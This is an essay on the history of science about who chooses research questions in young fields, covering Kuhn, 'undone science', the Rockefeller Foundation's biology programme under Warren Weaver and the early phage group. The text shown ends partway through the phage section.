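# Who chooses the research questions in young fields, and what goes unstudied: molecular biology, cybernetics, complexity science and AI alignment

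## What does it mean to set the agenda of a young field?

A research agenda is the set of questions that the people in a field treat as worth their time. In an established science, students learn much of the agenda from textbooks, which show them which problems are open and what a solution would look like. A young field has no such textbooks, so somebody has to choose the questions. Molecular biology was at this stage in the 1930s and 1940s. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, was at it in the 1940s, and complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, in the 1980s. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about whether their field is still at this stage. In all four fields, a fairly small number of funders, institute heads, informal leaders and meeting organisers have had a large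 say in which questions others studied and which went unstudied.

### Research without a paradigm

The standard account of young fields is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is past research so convincing that a whole community takes it as the model for further work. A field is preparadigmatic when its members do not yet share a theory, methods and model results for deciding which questions are worth asking.

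Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* uses the study of light before Newton as an example. One school held that light consists of particles streaming from objects, another that objects modify the medium between themselves and the eye, and a third that the eye sends something out. Each school built its theory around the observations it could explain best, and added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Since nobody could take a body of results for granted, each author started again from the foundations and wrote as much to argue against the other schools as to explain light.

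People in such a period do not agree on which facts to collect, because almost any fact might matter. Early compilers of electrical phenomena hardly ever mentioned that chaff, after flying to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. They took the bounce for a mechanical effect, when it was electrical repulsion. People also disagree about what would count as success. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a later chapter of the same book, describes how a paradigm gives a community "a criterion for choosing problems" that it can expect to solve. Without a paradigm, researchers argue at length about which methods and problems are legitimate, and the arguments mostly deepen the divisions between schools. Each school can point to its own progress, but an outsider sees very little overall.

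Nobody can interpret a collection of facts without some belief about which ones matter. Kuhn argues that if the facts don't supply that belief, it must come from a general philosophy, another science, or "personal and historical accident". He was writing about ideas, and he admits in the preface that his book has almost nothing on economic and social conditions. Applying his argument to funders and institutes is therefore an inference, though a small one. If accepted results don't settle the choice between two lines of work, a funder who pays for one and not the other settles it, and referees have no shared standard for judging that choice a bad one.

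A narrow choice of questions also has benefits. Some eighteenth-century electricians believed that electricity was a fluid. They could explain little of what was known about attraction and repulsion, but the belief led several of them to try to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then did much to give the field its first shared theory.

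Kuhn also softened the contrast between young and mature fields. In the preface he calls it "much too schematic", and in a 1969 postscript he grants that the early schools have paradigms too. On this later view, a field gains a different kind of paradigm as it matures, one that identifies solvable puzzles. Mature communities also exclude questions, including socially important ones that do not fit their tools. But they do so mostly by a shared standard, which one rich patron cannot easily change.

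### How people set an agenda

Agenda-setting authority is the power to influence which questions other researchers work on. Money is the obvious means. From the 1930s, the Rockefeller Foundation paid biologists to take up the methods of physics and chemistry. Control over research posts is another means. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, recalled that recent PhDs in Europe could not start research on AI, and that the heads of AI laboratories there were often older people with reputations in other fields. Naming a field is a third means. McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

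Early bacterial genetics provides examples of the remaining means. A teacher can redirect a student during training. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) reports that Francis Ryan, at Columbia in the 1940s, persuaded the young Joshua Lederberg that chemistry and genetics were closer than Lederberg had thought. Invitations can give a neglected subject an audience. The organisers of the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor Symposium devoted it to the genetics of microorganisms, a subject that Lederberg, in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli* (1995), remembers geneticists barely touching before the war. Standard methods and materials can keep a subject from being studied. After Robert Koch introduced a simple way of growing pure cultures in 1881, bacteriologists came to attribute reports of variation in bacteria to contamination.

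### One decider, or ten who agree

The choice of research questions is centralised when one funder, institute or leader decides most of what a field studies, and distributed when many people or groups decide separately. These are the ends of a scale, and a field can be at different points on it for different means of setting the agenda. For example, it might have dozens of small funders but only one meeting that everybody wants to attend.

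The number of deciders matters, but so does correlated judgement, the tendency of formally separate deciders to accept and reject the same things. Suppose ten funders each have a 10% chance of backing an unusual proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all consult the same advisers and share the same idea of good work, they all give the same answer, and the chance stays at 10%.

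Researchers can neglect the same question even without a common adviser. In 1946 Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria can recombine their genes, a form of sex. Zuckerman and Lederberg ask why nobody had looked before. Medical bacteriologists were busy with disease. Geneticists preferred larger organisms, where the results of a cross were easy to see. The Delft School, a Dutch group, studied microbes for their own sake, and its main figure, Martinus Beijerinck, rejected much of the medical doctrine and knew the work on plant hybrids. Nobody coordinated these communities, but they all assumed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting. Ferdinand Cohn had built this view into the classification of bacteria in 1875 by naming the whole group "fission fungi".

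Zuckerman and Lederberg judge that the experiment that revealed recombination in bacteria was feasible by 1908. Lederberg arrived in Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and had the result early in May. He has an obvious stake in thinking the discovery overdue, although he and Zuckerman checked memory against documents of the time. They also report that the methods of 1946 reveal recombination in only 5% of strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. An earlier experimenter who picked a strain at random would most likely have found no recombination, and that result would not have ruled it out in other strains. There is therefore good evidence that people were slow to ask the question, but weaker evidence that asking sooner would have brought the answer sooner.

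A single decider can fund a question that many committees would reject, since the committees may all share the same opinion. American AI research grew on money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, through an office run by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who hardly consulted the scientific establishment. McCarthy thought the field would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade advisory committees of physicists, mathematicians, biologists and psychologists. He benefited from the funding, however, and his claim can't be tested.

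### Undone science

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the sociological term "undone science" for research that is unfunded, incomplete or ignored even though some group, usually a social movement or civic organisation, thinks it is worth doing. They explain it partly by correlated judgement, though they don't use that term. They argue that elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, so research tends to follow what elites assume and want. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because funders differ and elites disagree.

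One of their four cases concerns the air around refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana. Residents suspected that emissions were making them ill, but there was little research on whether this was true. To get a general picture of air quality, regulators took a twenty-four-hour sample every sixth day. Louisiana's legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. Neither the samples nor the limits were much use for assessing the few minutes when a plant flares gas or has an accident. Activists therefore took their own samples with "buckets", cheap devices dating from 1994 that collect air over a period of minutes. They had the samples analysed by the regulators' laboratory method, which gave the results some standing. In Norco, Louisiana, where residents had recorded very high concentrations, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme.

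When activists compared their readings with the legal limit for benzene, a state official objected that nobody can apply such data to an ambient air standard. The official was right about the standard, but it is based on the assumption that averages are what matter for health, and the residents wanted to know whether the peaks matter. Shell's programme also measured long-term averages.

Gwen Ottinger, who did this part of the research, spent two years as a technical volunteer with two of the activist organisations, so the account is close to their view. Frickel and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to other sciences, and three of their four cases come from health and the environment.

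Calling research undone science also claims less than calling it a neglected direction, which is a line of research that gets less effort than its expected value would justify. The residents wanted the peaks measured, which is enough to make that work undone science. To call it a neglected direction, one would have to estimate what the answer was worth and how much effort it would take to get. Frickel and colleagues point out that research one group badly wants may seem to another not worth doing, or even dangerous.

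### Five reasons why a question goes unstudied

A gap in the literature can have at least five causes.

A funder may have refused to fund the work. In the early 1970s the head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to review AI. According to McCarthy's review of the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, the council wanted help deciding on applications. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on the BBC, holds that the report began one of the dry periods in British funding for AI.

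A question can also go unstudied because nobody proposed it. Manufacturers began mass-producing CFCs, a class of very stable industrial chemicals, in the 1930s after some assessment of the risks. Wehling (2021) recounts in *Why Science Does Not Know* that the relevant scientists did not consider that CFCs might rise to the stratosphere, break up there and destroy ozone. He connects such blind spots to the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck's 1935 argument that the training that enables scientists to see a pattern also leaves them unable to see what contradicts it.

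Some questions are asked too early to be answered. Francis Bacon's seventeenth-century catalogue of facts about heat included the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for any theory to explain until long afterwards.

Other questions are feasible but unfashionable. Bacteriologists avoided experiments on variation because such work had a reputation for error. Joanna Kempner, one of Frickel's co-authors, interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities and found that unwritten rules held them back more often than formal ones did. They had learned these unwritten rules by watching what happened to colleagues. According to work by June Jeon that Wehling describes, researchers who drop a topic when the money ends may even see doing so as a sign of maturity. Zuckerman and Lederberg add that the people who take on risky questions have either secure reputations or little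 to lose. Lederberg himself had little to lose in 1946, when he was a medical student who did not need a publishable thesis.

Finally, an idea may go unstudied because researchers looked at it and rightly dropped it. Eighteenth-century astronomers could not derive the moon's motion from Newton's law of gravitation, and some suggested changing the law at short distances. In 1750 one of them found out how to derive the motion from the existing law, which left little reason to study the alternative.

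The remedy depends on why a question goes unstudied. If funders have refused it, extra funders help directly, provided they judge differently from the old ones. If nobody has thought of it, extra funders help only if they bring in people with different training. Secure jobs help with unfashionable questions, and better instruments or theory help with premature ones. Rightly abandoned ideas need no remedy, but outsiders may not be able to tell them from the others. A question can also go unstudied for several reasons at once. For example, before 1946, nobody had proposed studying sex in bacteria, and the subject was slightly disreputable.

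### Evidence about work that nobody did

*Absences* (2014), a note on method for sociologists of science, raises the question "How does one study what is not there?" The historian Robert Proctor, whom Wehling quotes, proposed a "history of scientific nonevents" in 1995. A decision not to do an experiment often leaves no record, unlike an experiment, which usually leaves notebooks and a paper.

Historians have to rely on a few kinds of evidence, such as rejected plans, the files of the people who rejected them, and letters, especially from people who disagreed with where a field was going. McCarthy recommends old grant proposals, funders' internal memoranda and referees' reports, since a proposal often states hopes that never reach a published paper. Letters, circulated drafts and attendance at meetings can also show who belonged to an informal circle. Kuhn suggested using them to find groups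 such as the early researchers on bacterial viruses, who were hard to identify before they became famous. Historians also need to check participants' memories against such papers. McCarthy's model for this work is Herbert Stoyan, who began a history of the programming language LISP while unable to leave East Germany, wrote to everyone involved in the early work, and ended up knowing more about it than any of them.

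The remaining evidence that a question went unstudied is that somebody else answered it later. Zuckerman and Lederberg call a discovery "postmature" if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, would have understood it, and could have appreciated its implications. They concede that such judgments are conjecture after the fact.

These traces are biased in different ways. Funders' files record what they refused, but not the ideas that people kept to themselves because they expected a refusal. Later answers reveal only the questions that led somewhere. Sex in bacteria became a case study because it exists and turned out to matter, and historians have no such reason to write up an equally neglected question with a dull answer. McCarthy complains that histories of AI similarly leave out the "also-rans" whose ideas came to nothing. A collection of famous neglected ideas therefore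 exaggerates how much is lost through a typical refusal. It also leaves out every good question that nobody has yet taken up, so the total loss could be larger or smaller than the famous cases suggest. For a fairer estimate, a historian would have to take all the proposals that one funder turned down in a given year and find out what became of each.

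## What did one foundation's programme do to biology?

In the 1930s one official had unusual influence over what biologists studied. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, in 1932. Academic scientists had few other funders, because government and industry mostly paid for research that they designed and carried out themselves. Weaver's division had about $2 million a year, which Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, calls a large percentage of all the money for research in the country. Weaver wanted to use the money to bring the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry into biology.

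The choice of research questions in this programme was almost entirely centralised. Kohler (1976), in *The management of science*, used the Foundation's memos to follow the programme from its first plan to the late 1930s.

### A foundation that had avoided choosing

Before Weaver arrived, the Rockefeller charities tried hard not to pick research projects. In the 1920s they gave buildings and endowment to a few strong universities, which decided how to spend the income. Committees of the National Research Council, a body of scientists, chose who received fellowships. The trustees were conservative men of affairs who feared that critics would accuse them of dictating to science. Even between 1929 and 1932, the natural sciences division put 67% of the $11.9 million it spent into capital investment and about 3%, or $368,000, into individual research grants.

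This policy succeeded, and American universities grew until a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer afford to influence all of academic science. Its officers could stay influential only by concentrating on part of it. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the separate Rockefeller boards into one Foundation with a division for each large area of knowledge. The officers of each division would decide which research to support.

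The natural sciences division had no settled focus when Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, became its director in 1930. He proposed concentrating on the basic research behind agriculture and forestry. Spoehr resigned in August 1931, and the Foundation's president, the mathematical physicist Max Mason, recruited Weaver, an old friend and co-author of his textbook on electromagnetism. If Spoehr had stayed, the division might have spent the decade on photosynthesis and trees. Kohler concludes that the choice of fields was largely a historical accident, which is what Kuhn expected when researchers have no shared theory to guide their choice of questions.

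Weaver's idea was not original. T. H. Morgan's school of geneticists already expected the next big advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene. Biologists had long hoped to borrow from physics and chemistry, and knew from experience how hard that was. What was new was a patron who selected projects by how well they fitted a plan. According to the 1933 programme statement, which Rees quotes, officers had previously chosen mainly between scientific leaders and institutions, but would now choose between fields first.

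### From a broad plan to a narrow one

Weaver's first plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science. Its main sections were the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes"; the same three sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere; genetics; and quantitative psychology. Smaller sections dealt with the structure of matter, physical and colloidal chemistry, and probability and statistics.

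Mason removed psychology and all the smaller sections. He kept earth science but regarded it as marginal, and the trustees ended it in 1934 after a few small grants. That left vital processes, including genetics. Mason also ruled that a project had to serve the programme, not just be interesting.

Weaver had now lost the subjects he knew best, and at first he relied heavily on Alan Gregg, who ran the medical sciences division and wanted to put psychiatry on a scientific footing. In December 1933 they presented their work to the trustees as a single programme, which included "psychobiology", hormones, vitamins, sex biology, embryology, genetics and biochemistry. Weaver promoted it with some fervour, asking in a report of February 1934 whether genetics could become good enough to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether people could learn enough about their own vital processes to make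 human behaviour rational. Kohler thinks the partnership protected Weaver's basic biology when many people blamed physical science for the Depression and some called for a moratorium on research.

Weaver began to move away from psychobiology the following year. In 1937 Fosdick, by then president, transferred hormones, nutrition and sex biology to Gregg, and Weaver used the opening to add organic and physical chemistry. Researchers whose subjects were dropped from Weaver's list could therefore sometimes still apply elsewhere in the Foundation. Hormone researchers could go to Gregg, but geologists had nobody there to apply to after 1934.

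### The project grant

Weaver originally planned to combine several kinds of support. Expert committees would award fellowships, and young scientists who had held one would get grants of $100 to $1,000 for small pieces of work. Universities would receive larger sums for their own research committees to divide up. Weaver's officers would give medium-sized grants for particular projects.

During the Depression, the yield on the Foundation's securities fell from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, and Weaver had to suspend the grants to institutions and many of the small grants. After a review in 1934, the trustees abolished the "fluid" grants that universities could spend as they liked and trimmed the National Research Council's fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. Most of these savings came out of money that people outside the Foundation had been allocating,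 so the Foundation's officers now decided how to spend a larger share of the smaller budget.

Weaver came to rely mainly on project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years. They typically paid for physical scientists and biologists to work together on applying a physical technique to a biological problem. One went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University to use heavy water in biological experiments, and another to Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. The grants were large enough that the trustees did not complain of scattering money about, but small enough not to look extravagant. Because each grant funded a specific piece of work, Weaver could also discreetly influence the design of that work.

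By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. Thirty-one were in the United States, and of the eight in Europe, six were in biochemistry. At the average rate, all 39 would have cost about $260,000 a year, roughly an eighth of the $2 million Rees reports for the division in 1932. A patron can evidently steer a good deal of research with a modest part of its budget if the recipients have few other sources of funding.

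According to the Rockefeller Foundation's own account, Weaver and three full-time programme officers sought out physicists and chemists whose work might help biology and persuaded them that biology was where they could do the most original work.

### The objections of 1934

The review that ended the fluid grants also produced the best contemporary arguments against Weaver's approach. The trustees were worried about money and the state of the country, and one of them, Ernest Hopkins, wanted to move much of the budget to the study of crime. Fosdick, who led the review, asked a group of scientific experts for their views on the vital processes programme and made Simon Flexner their chairman. Flexner directed the Rockefeller Institute, a separate medical research centre where department heads followed their own ideas. Kohler suggests that Fosdick may have chosen Flexner because he was known to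 dislike the Foundation's programmes.

Flexner argued that any such plan would inevitably exclude some areas of research and draw scientists into others for the grants rather than out of interest in the work. He considered physical and chemical methods general tools, not a new programme. He also found it anomalous that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology and medicine. When Fosdick asked whether he would have supported the programme as a trustee, Flexner replied that he would have approved parts of it, but thought he could have pointed to projects framed to fit the Foundation's scheme with less regard for whether they were feasible.

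Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, opposed any interference with individual genius and asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". William Howell, a retired physiologist from Johns Hopkins University, also feared that favoured programmes would damage the independence of science. But he did not want the Foundation to follow scientific fashion, and suggested that it set some long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to lead.

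Flexner had plenty of authority of his own to set research agendas. Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life* describes how he used more than thirty years as the Institute's director, the chief editorship of the *Journal of Experimental Medicine* and several foundation trusteeships to shape experimental biology in America. He did this mostly by choosing people and then leaving them alone. So Fosdick was deciding only how a powerful man should influence biology, whether by hiring people or by selecting their problems.

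The experts had not settled much, so Fosdick turned to David Edsall, a trustee and dean of Harvard Medical School. Edsall believed in applying physical science to biology and had supported Weaver throughout, but he thought Weaver and Mason were promising too much. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly, said it might be very important in a few decades, and saw no good evidence that large sums would bring quick solutions. He advised backing schemes that looked good, even risky or expensive ones, but not rushing into a comprehensive plan in the hope that money alone would produce results.

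In his report of December 1934, Fosdick conceded much of Flexner's case. He wrote that if a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions will develop a zeal for those subjects. Funds bring the "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", and well-meaning trustees may choose badly. As safeguards, he expected the people who held this power to exercise critical judgement, common sense, wide understanding and vigilance.

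Fosdick kept the programme anyway. In a private letter he complained that the experts had mostly gone back over old quarrels about planning and about whether universities or institutes should do research. He thought the reorganisation of 1928 had settled both questions. For him the remaining issue was how fast and how far Weaver should go, and he followed Edsall's view that the officers should keep their freedom to choose but choose more carefully. These policy reasons explain why a foundation with a shrinking income would want to concentrate its funding, but they don't address Flexner's prediction about how this would affect scientists' choices.

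That prediction is hard to check even with the papers in hand. The Bodleian Libraries in Oxford hold a three-page *Concrete memorandum forwarded to the Rockefeller Foundation, June 16th, 1935*, perhaps by Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who studied embryos. Its section on crystal physics applied to biology indicates an intention to use X-ray crystallography, a technique that Weaver particularly liked. If Needham wrote it, he might have been telling Weaver what he wanted to hear. But Needham belonged to a small discussion group, the Theoretical Biology Club, with the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, so his interest could just as well have been genuine, and we can't tell which from the typescript.

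### Embryology, biophysics and the rule for investing

Flexner was right that the plan would leave some areas out, and Weaver explained in his reports how he chose them. He looked for fields with some past success and much unrealised potential. He wanted to avoid fields so poor that they would need a large investment before showing results, and fields so well supplied that more money would add little.

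Weaver judged experimental embryology small but healthy. He expected important advances once people could analyse developing embryos with biochemical and X-ray methods, but thought this was some way off, so he was content to leave the field small. Nutrition was large and important, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it, and he confined himself to the biochemistry of vitamins. He favoured biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics most, since they had established problems, facilities and recruits, and could use the new techniques immediately.

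Biophysics failed the test for the opposite reason to nutrition. It had no agreed core of problems, no academic standing and hardly any university departments. Weaver called it an "orphan subject" and saw that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they could not count on a permanent job. In 1938 the Foundation was unwilling to endow the chairs, build the laboratories and spend the years training recruits that the field needed. Weaver did, however, recommend it to a new foundation that wanted advice, as an opportunity for patrons with faith and patience.

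A single patron can reasonably avoid fields that lack jobs and departments. But if every patron reasons the same way, even without a common adviser, nobody pays to start a field, and the same lack of jobs and departments puts off the next patron. Weaver's referral to another foundation was an attempt to get around this problem, but it could work only if that foundation was more patient than his own.

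Embryology is a better test of Weaver's judgement, because a talented group attempted work he thought premature. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported that a small region of the early embryo, the "organizer", directs the formation of the body's main axis. *Optimistic Analysis* (Witkowski, 1987) describes how Needham and colleagues at Cambridge searched for the organizer's biochemical basis between 1933 and 1938 without finding it. Fifty years after Spemann and Mangold's paper, specialists still wrote that the study of such effects was in its infancy. This supports Weaver's view that the time was not ripe, though a larger effort in the 1930s might have brought progress sooner.

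Biologists kept working on the subject despite his lack of enthusiasm. *The conquest of vitalism or the eclipse of organicism?* (2013) cites substantial work on the chemistry of the organizer from 1949 and 1954, and mentions an embryology institute at Padua that the Foundation had funded. The article is mainly about organicism, the view that biologists must study living things as organised wholes and not only as collections of molecules. It follows networks of biologists from the 1920s to the 1970s, many of them connected with the Theoretical Biology Club, and argues that organicism persisted as molecular biology rose, contrary to the usual account that it faded. It also argues that the standing and cohesion of these groups did at least as much as the ideas to make organicism persuasive. A line of work with a loyal group behind it could evidently survive the indifference of the largest patron.

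### Did the money make molecular biology?

Weaver used the term "molecular biology" in the Foundation's annual report for 1938, probably the first time anyone had. In his autobiography, which Rees quotes, he called reorienting the Foundation's science programme the most important thing he had ever been able to do. He estimated there that its grants in experimental biology between 1932 and 1959 came to roughly $90 million.

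Weaver also looked for more objective evidence. The geneticist George Beadle identified eighteen Nobel laureates from 1954 to 1965 whose work had involved some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen had received help from the Foundation, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. The early dates are good evidence that Weaver's officers could spot talent, but weak evidence that the money changed what the laureates did. The Foundation was the main private supporter of basic biology, so a large share of able biologists would have received its money at some point. If it had supported four out of five of them, we would expect about fourteen of the eighteen laureates to have received grants even if the grants had made no difference. The count also leaves out the grantees who won nothing and the people the officers turned away.

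Max Delbrück, a physicist who turned to biology and later led the group that studied bacterial viruses, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions without the Foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support into the mid-1940s. People may exaggerate their debt when they write to old benefactors, but Delbrück did change fields, and his account gives specific dates.

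Kohler's case that the programme had a strong influence rests on biochemistry. Few of Weaver's grantees in the field were conventional academic biochemists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were notably absent. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work, so he funded physicists, chemists and physiologists. He also paid for a number of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States, machines that spin samples fast enough to separate large molecules. By the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists, many from the Foundation's programme, knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges. Like ARPA in early AI, the Foundation was a single patron backing newcomers whom the established leaders would probably have turned down.

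Weaver claimed less at the time than he did in his autobiography. In 1936 he admitted that a considerable part of his support had increased the amount of research "without changing, in any significant way, the nature or quality" of it. He thought the real successes were a few projects that would not otherwise have happened, such as those of the chemist Linus Pauling and of William Astbury, who used X-rays to study the structure of proteins. He considered even these successes still more potential than actual. I am inclined to believe the admission, because an official reporting to his employers has good reason to exaggerate his results.

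In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Kay goes further than Kohler and argues that molecular biology did not develop at random. Her book examines the Foundation's alliance with the California Institute of Technology and connects the programme with hopes of managing human behaviour, which Weaver expressed in his 1934 appeal. She also documents how grantees could set the Foundation's agenda. In 1945 Pauling and Beadle sent the Foundation a $6 million plan for fifteen years of work on the central problems of biology, and protein research became central to its programme.

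The main dissenter is Pnina Abir-Am, whose 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science* disputes that the Foundation had a direct effect on the rise of molecular biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. Abir-Am accepts that the Foundation was one of the steadiest funders and that it sped up the molecular study of life. But she holds that it mostly moved techniques from physics into biology under the control of physicists, which she calls colonisation. Molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, and by then governments had displaced private foundations as the main patrons. In her view, the Foundation's having paid for much of the earlier work does not show that it created the discipline.

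Four historians replied in the same journal in 1984. One of them, Edward Yoxen, doubted that the transfer of technology was central to the programme. In an earlier essay he had described the programme as an attempt to select problems, experimental systems and methods together, and to change what counted as an explanation in biology. If he is right, the Foundation influenced biologists' questions as well as their equipment. Abir-Am answered that Yoxen was wrong to assume that the officers' philosophy had shaped how they gave out money.

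García Deister tests the disagreement on the operon model of gene regulation, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod published in 1961. An operon is a group of neighbouring genes that a bacterium switches on and off together. In Jacob and Monod's example, the genes let the bacterium use lactose, a sugar. A repressor protein blocks these genes when there is no lactose. When lactose appears, it binds to the repressor and disables it, and the cell starts to make the enzymes it needs.

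García Deister argues that nobody had posed in advance the problem that the operon solved, although historians often present it as one of the fundamental problems that the Foundation had wanted biologists to solve. Gene regulation was not among the great problems in Pauling's plan of 1945. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod, on another floor, was studying how bacteria start producing an enzyme. Gene regulation became a problem they could work on together only after they came to see their results as two instances of the same phenomenon. In the mid-1950s, the Foundation contributed mostly equipment.

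This is good evidence against the idea that Weaver's officers set the questions biologists worked on, but it is a single case, from a French laboratory late in the programme. Equipment also affects which questions people can ask. An ultracentrifuge lets a laboratory study problems it otherwise could not, even if the patron who paid for the machine never thought of them.

Historians disagree partly about what "molecular biology" means. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, points out that Weaver used the term for almost any use of delicate modern instruments to study the fine structure of living things. By the 1950s it had a narrower meaning, the study of how DNA carries genetic information and how cells use that information to make proteins. Weaver has a strong claim to have promoted molecular biology in his own sense, and an indirect claim to have promoted the narrower field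 through Astbury's laboratory, which he favoured and which took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the class of molecules that includes DNA. The historians' factual disagreement is about what the grantees would have studied without him.

The same uncertainty limits what any of them can establish about unfunded work. The files that Kohler used show which subjects the officers cut and why, but not what a forestry programme would have discovered. Kay's evidence about Caltech shows how a favoured institution and its patron shaped each other's plans, but reveals little about the institutions the patron passed over. If Abir-Am is right that the patron changed few people's questions, he deserves less blame as well as less credit, because he cannot have diverted many people from better questions. He may still have wasted money that others could have used. The operon shows that an important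 question can arise outside any plan, but not how many such questions a plan prevents.

### Leaving the field

The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the Foundation's papers, dates the experimental biology programme from 1933 to 1951 and credits Weaver with planning the Foundation's withdrawal. Government and industry had begun to pay more for molecular biology than the Foundation could match. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a history by a science-policy research centre, reports that Weaver presented a plan in 1951 to redirect the money, although he had badly wanted to keep federal funds from taking over and had advised against letting them. The withdrawal was gradual, since Weaver's total of $90 million includes grants up to 1959 and Monod was still getting equipment in the mid-1950s.

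The new federal agencies were much larger and relied on panels of scientists to review proposals, so their directors had less personal discretion than Weaver. Kohler regrets this because he thinks public money tended to go to practical ends or to lack the guidance of a "keen and discriminating vision". Flexner would presumably have regretted the loss of the manager less. The panels moved the choice of projects from one outsider to many insiders, but they still did not give scientists the freedom of the Rockefeller Institute.

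Weaver turned to agriculture, the subject that Spoehr had wanted the division to support twenty years earlier. The Foundation returned to molecular biology in 1984, this time to study rice, which plant biologists had largely neglected even though it was a staple food for much of the world. Rice had no genetic map, and nobody had shown that new genes could be inserted into it. The officers again placed grants carefully and persuaded reluctant laboratories to take up the work. Researchers had a map by 1988 and had inserted the first genes by 1990. Some 700 scientists from about 30 countries took part before the programme closed in 2000.

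## What did the bacterial virus group gain and miss?

The researchers who studied bacterial viruses in the 1940s had no institute or budget of their own, but they agreed on which viruses to study. That agreement affected which questions they could answer.

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. In the best-known kind of infection, a phage attaches to a bacterium and multiplies inside it. After about twenty minutes, the bacterium bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. Max Delbrück, whom the Rockefeller Foundation had helped move from physics into biology, hoped to use this short cycle to learn how genes copy themselves.

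### A network with a leader

Delbrück came to phages by accident. He went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to learn fruit-fly genetics, but could not get through the jargon. Then he met Emory Ellis, who had isolated a phage from Los Angeles sewage. When a phage lands on a dish covered with bacteria, it and its descendants kill the bacteria around them and leave a visible hole, so a researcher can count viruses by counting holes. In a 1978 interview for the Caltech Archives, Delbrück recalled that such simple experiments had seemed beyond his wildest dreams. They worked together for a year. Then, according to Delbrück, the sponsor of Ellis's cancer research fellowship decided that phages were too far from cancer, and Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice.

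Delbrück carried on, and in 1940 he became a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy, and in 1943 he invited the microbiologist Alfred Hershey to visit. In *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Hayes (1993) describes these three as the nucleus of the phage group. Delbrück and Luria spent most summers at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, where others often joined them.

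In 1945 Delbrück started an annual summer course there. He later thought Luria had been its main promoter, because Luria believed the field would never become important without more people. Applicants needed some calculus and had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers. About 130 people took the course in its first ten years, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück valued the others too, because they could now understand the phage literature.

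Delbrück once said that the phage group "wasn't much of a group", only people who told each other openly what they were doing. Hayes, who plainly admired him, makes him sound more powerful, calling him a father figure whose rare praise people coveted and who was famous for answering new results with "I don't believe a word of it". Delbrück had little money to give anyone, but he could influence what people studied by training them, inviting them to small meetings and doubting their results.

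### Seven viruses and one bacterium

Until 1944 most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, it was hard to tell whether they disagreed or were studying different viruses. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", under which researchers would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of the bacterium *E. coli*.

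Delbrück could not enforce the treaty, but researchers had a good reason to keep to it. Anyone who worked on T2 could build on what others had learned about it, much as AI researchers gain from testing their systems on a common benchmark. The seven phages were also fairly varied. They fell into four groups by their reactions with antibodies, and they took between 13 and 45 minutes to burst a cell.

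The benefits were clear by March 1950, when Caltech held a conference on viruses. The proceedings, which Delbrück (1950) edited as *Viruses 1950*, end with a syllabus on phage by him and eight colleagues. It combines Hershey's work on mutants with electron microscopy by Thomas Anderson and chemistry by Seymour Cohen, much of it on the same few viruses. It also compares the number of particles visible under an electron microscope with the number that biological methods showed could infect a cell. The microscope showed twice as many particles as the biological methods for T2, 20% fewer for T4 and 30% more for T6. This rough agreement was good evidence that the particles in the pictures were the viruses making the holes, and that a single one was enough to make a hole.

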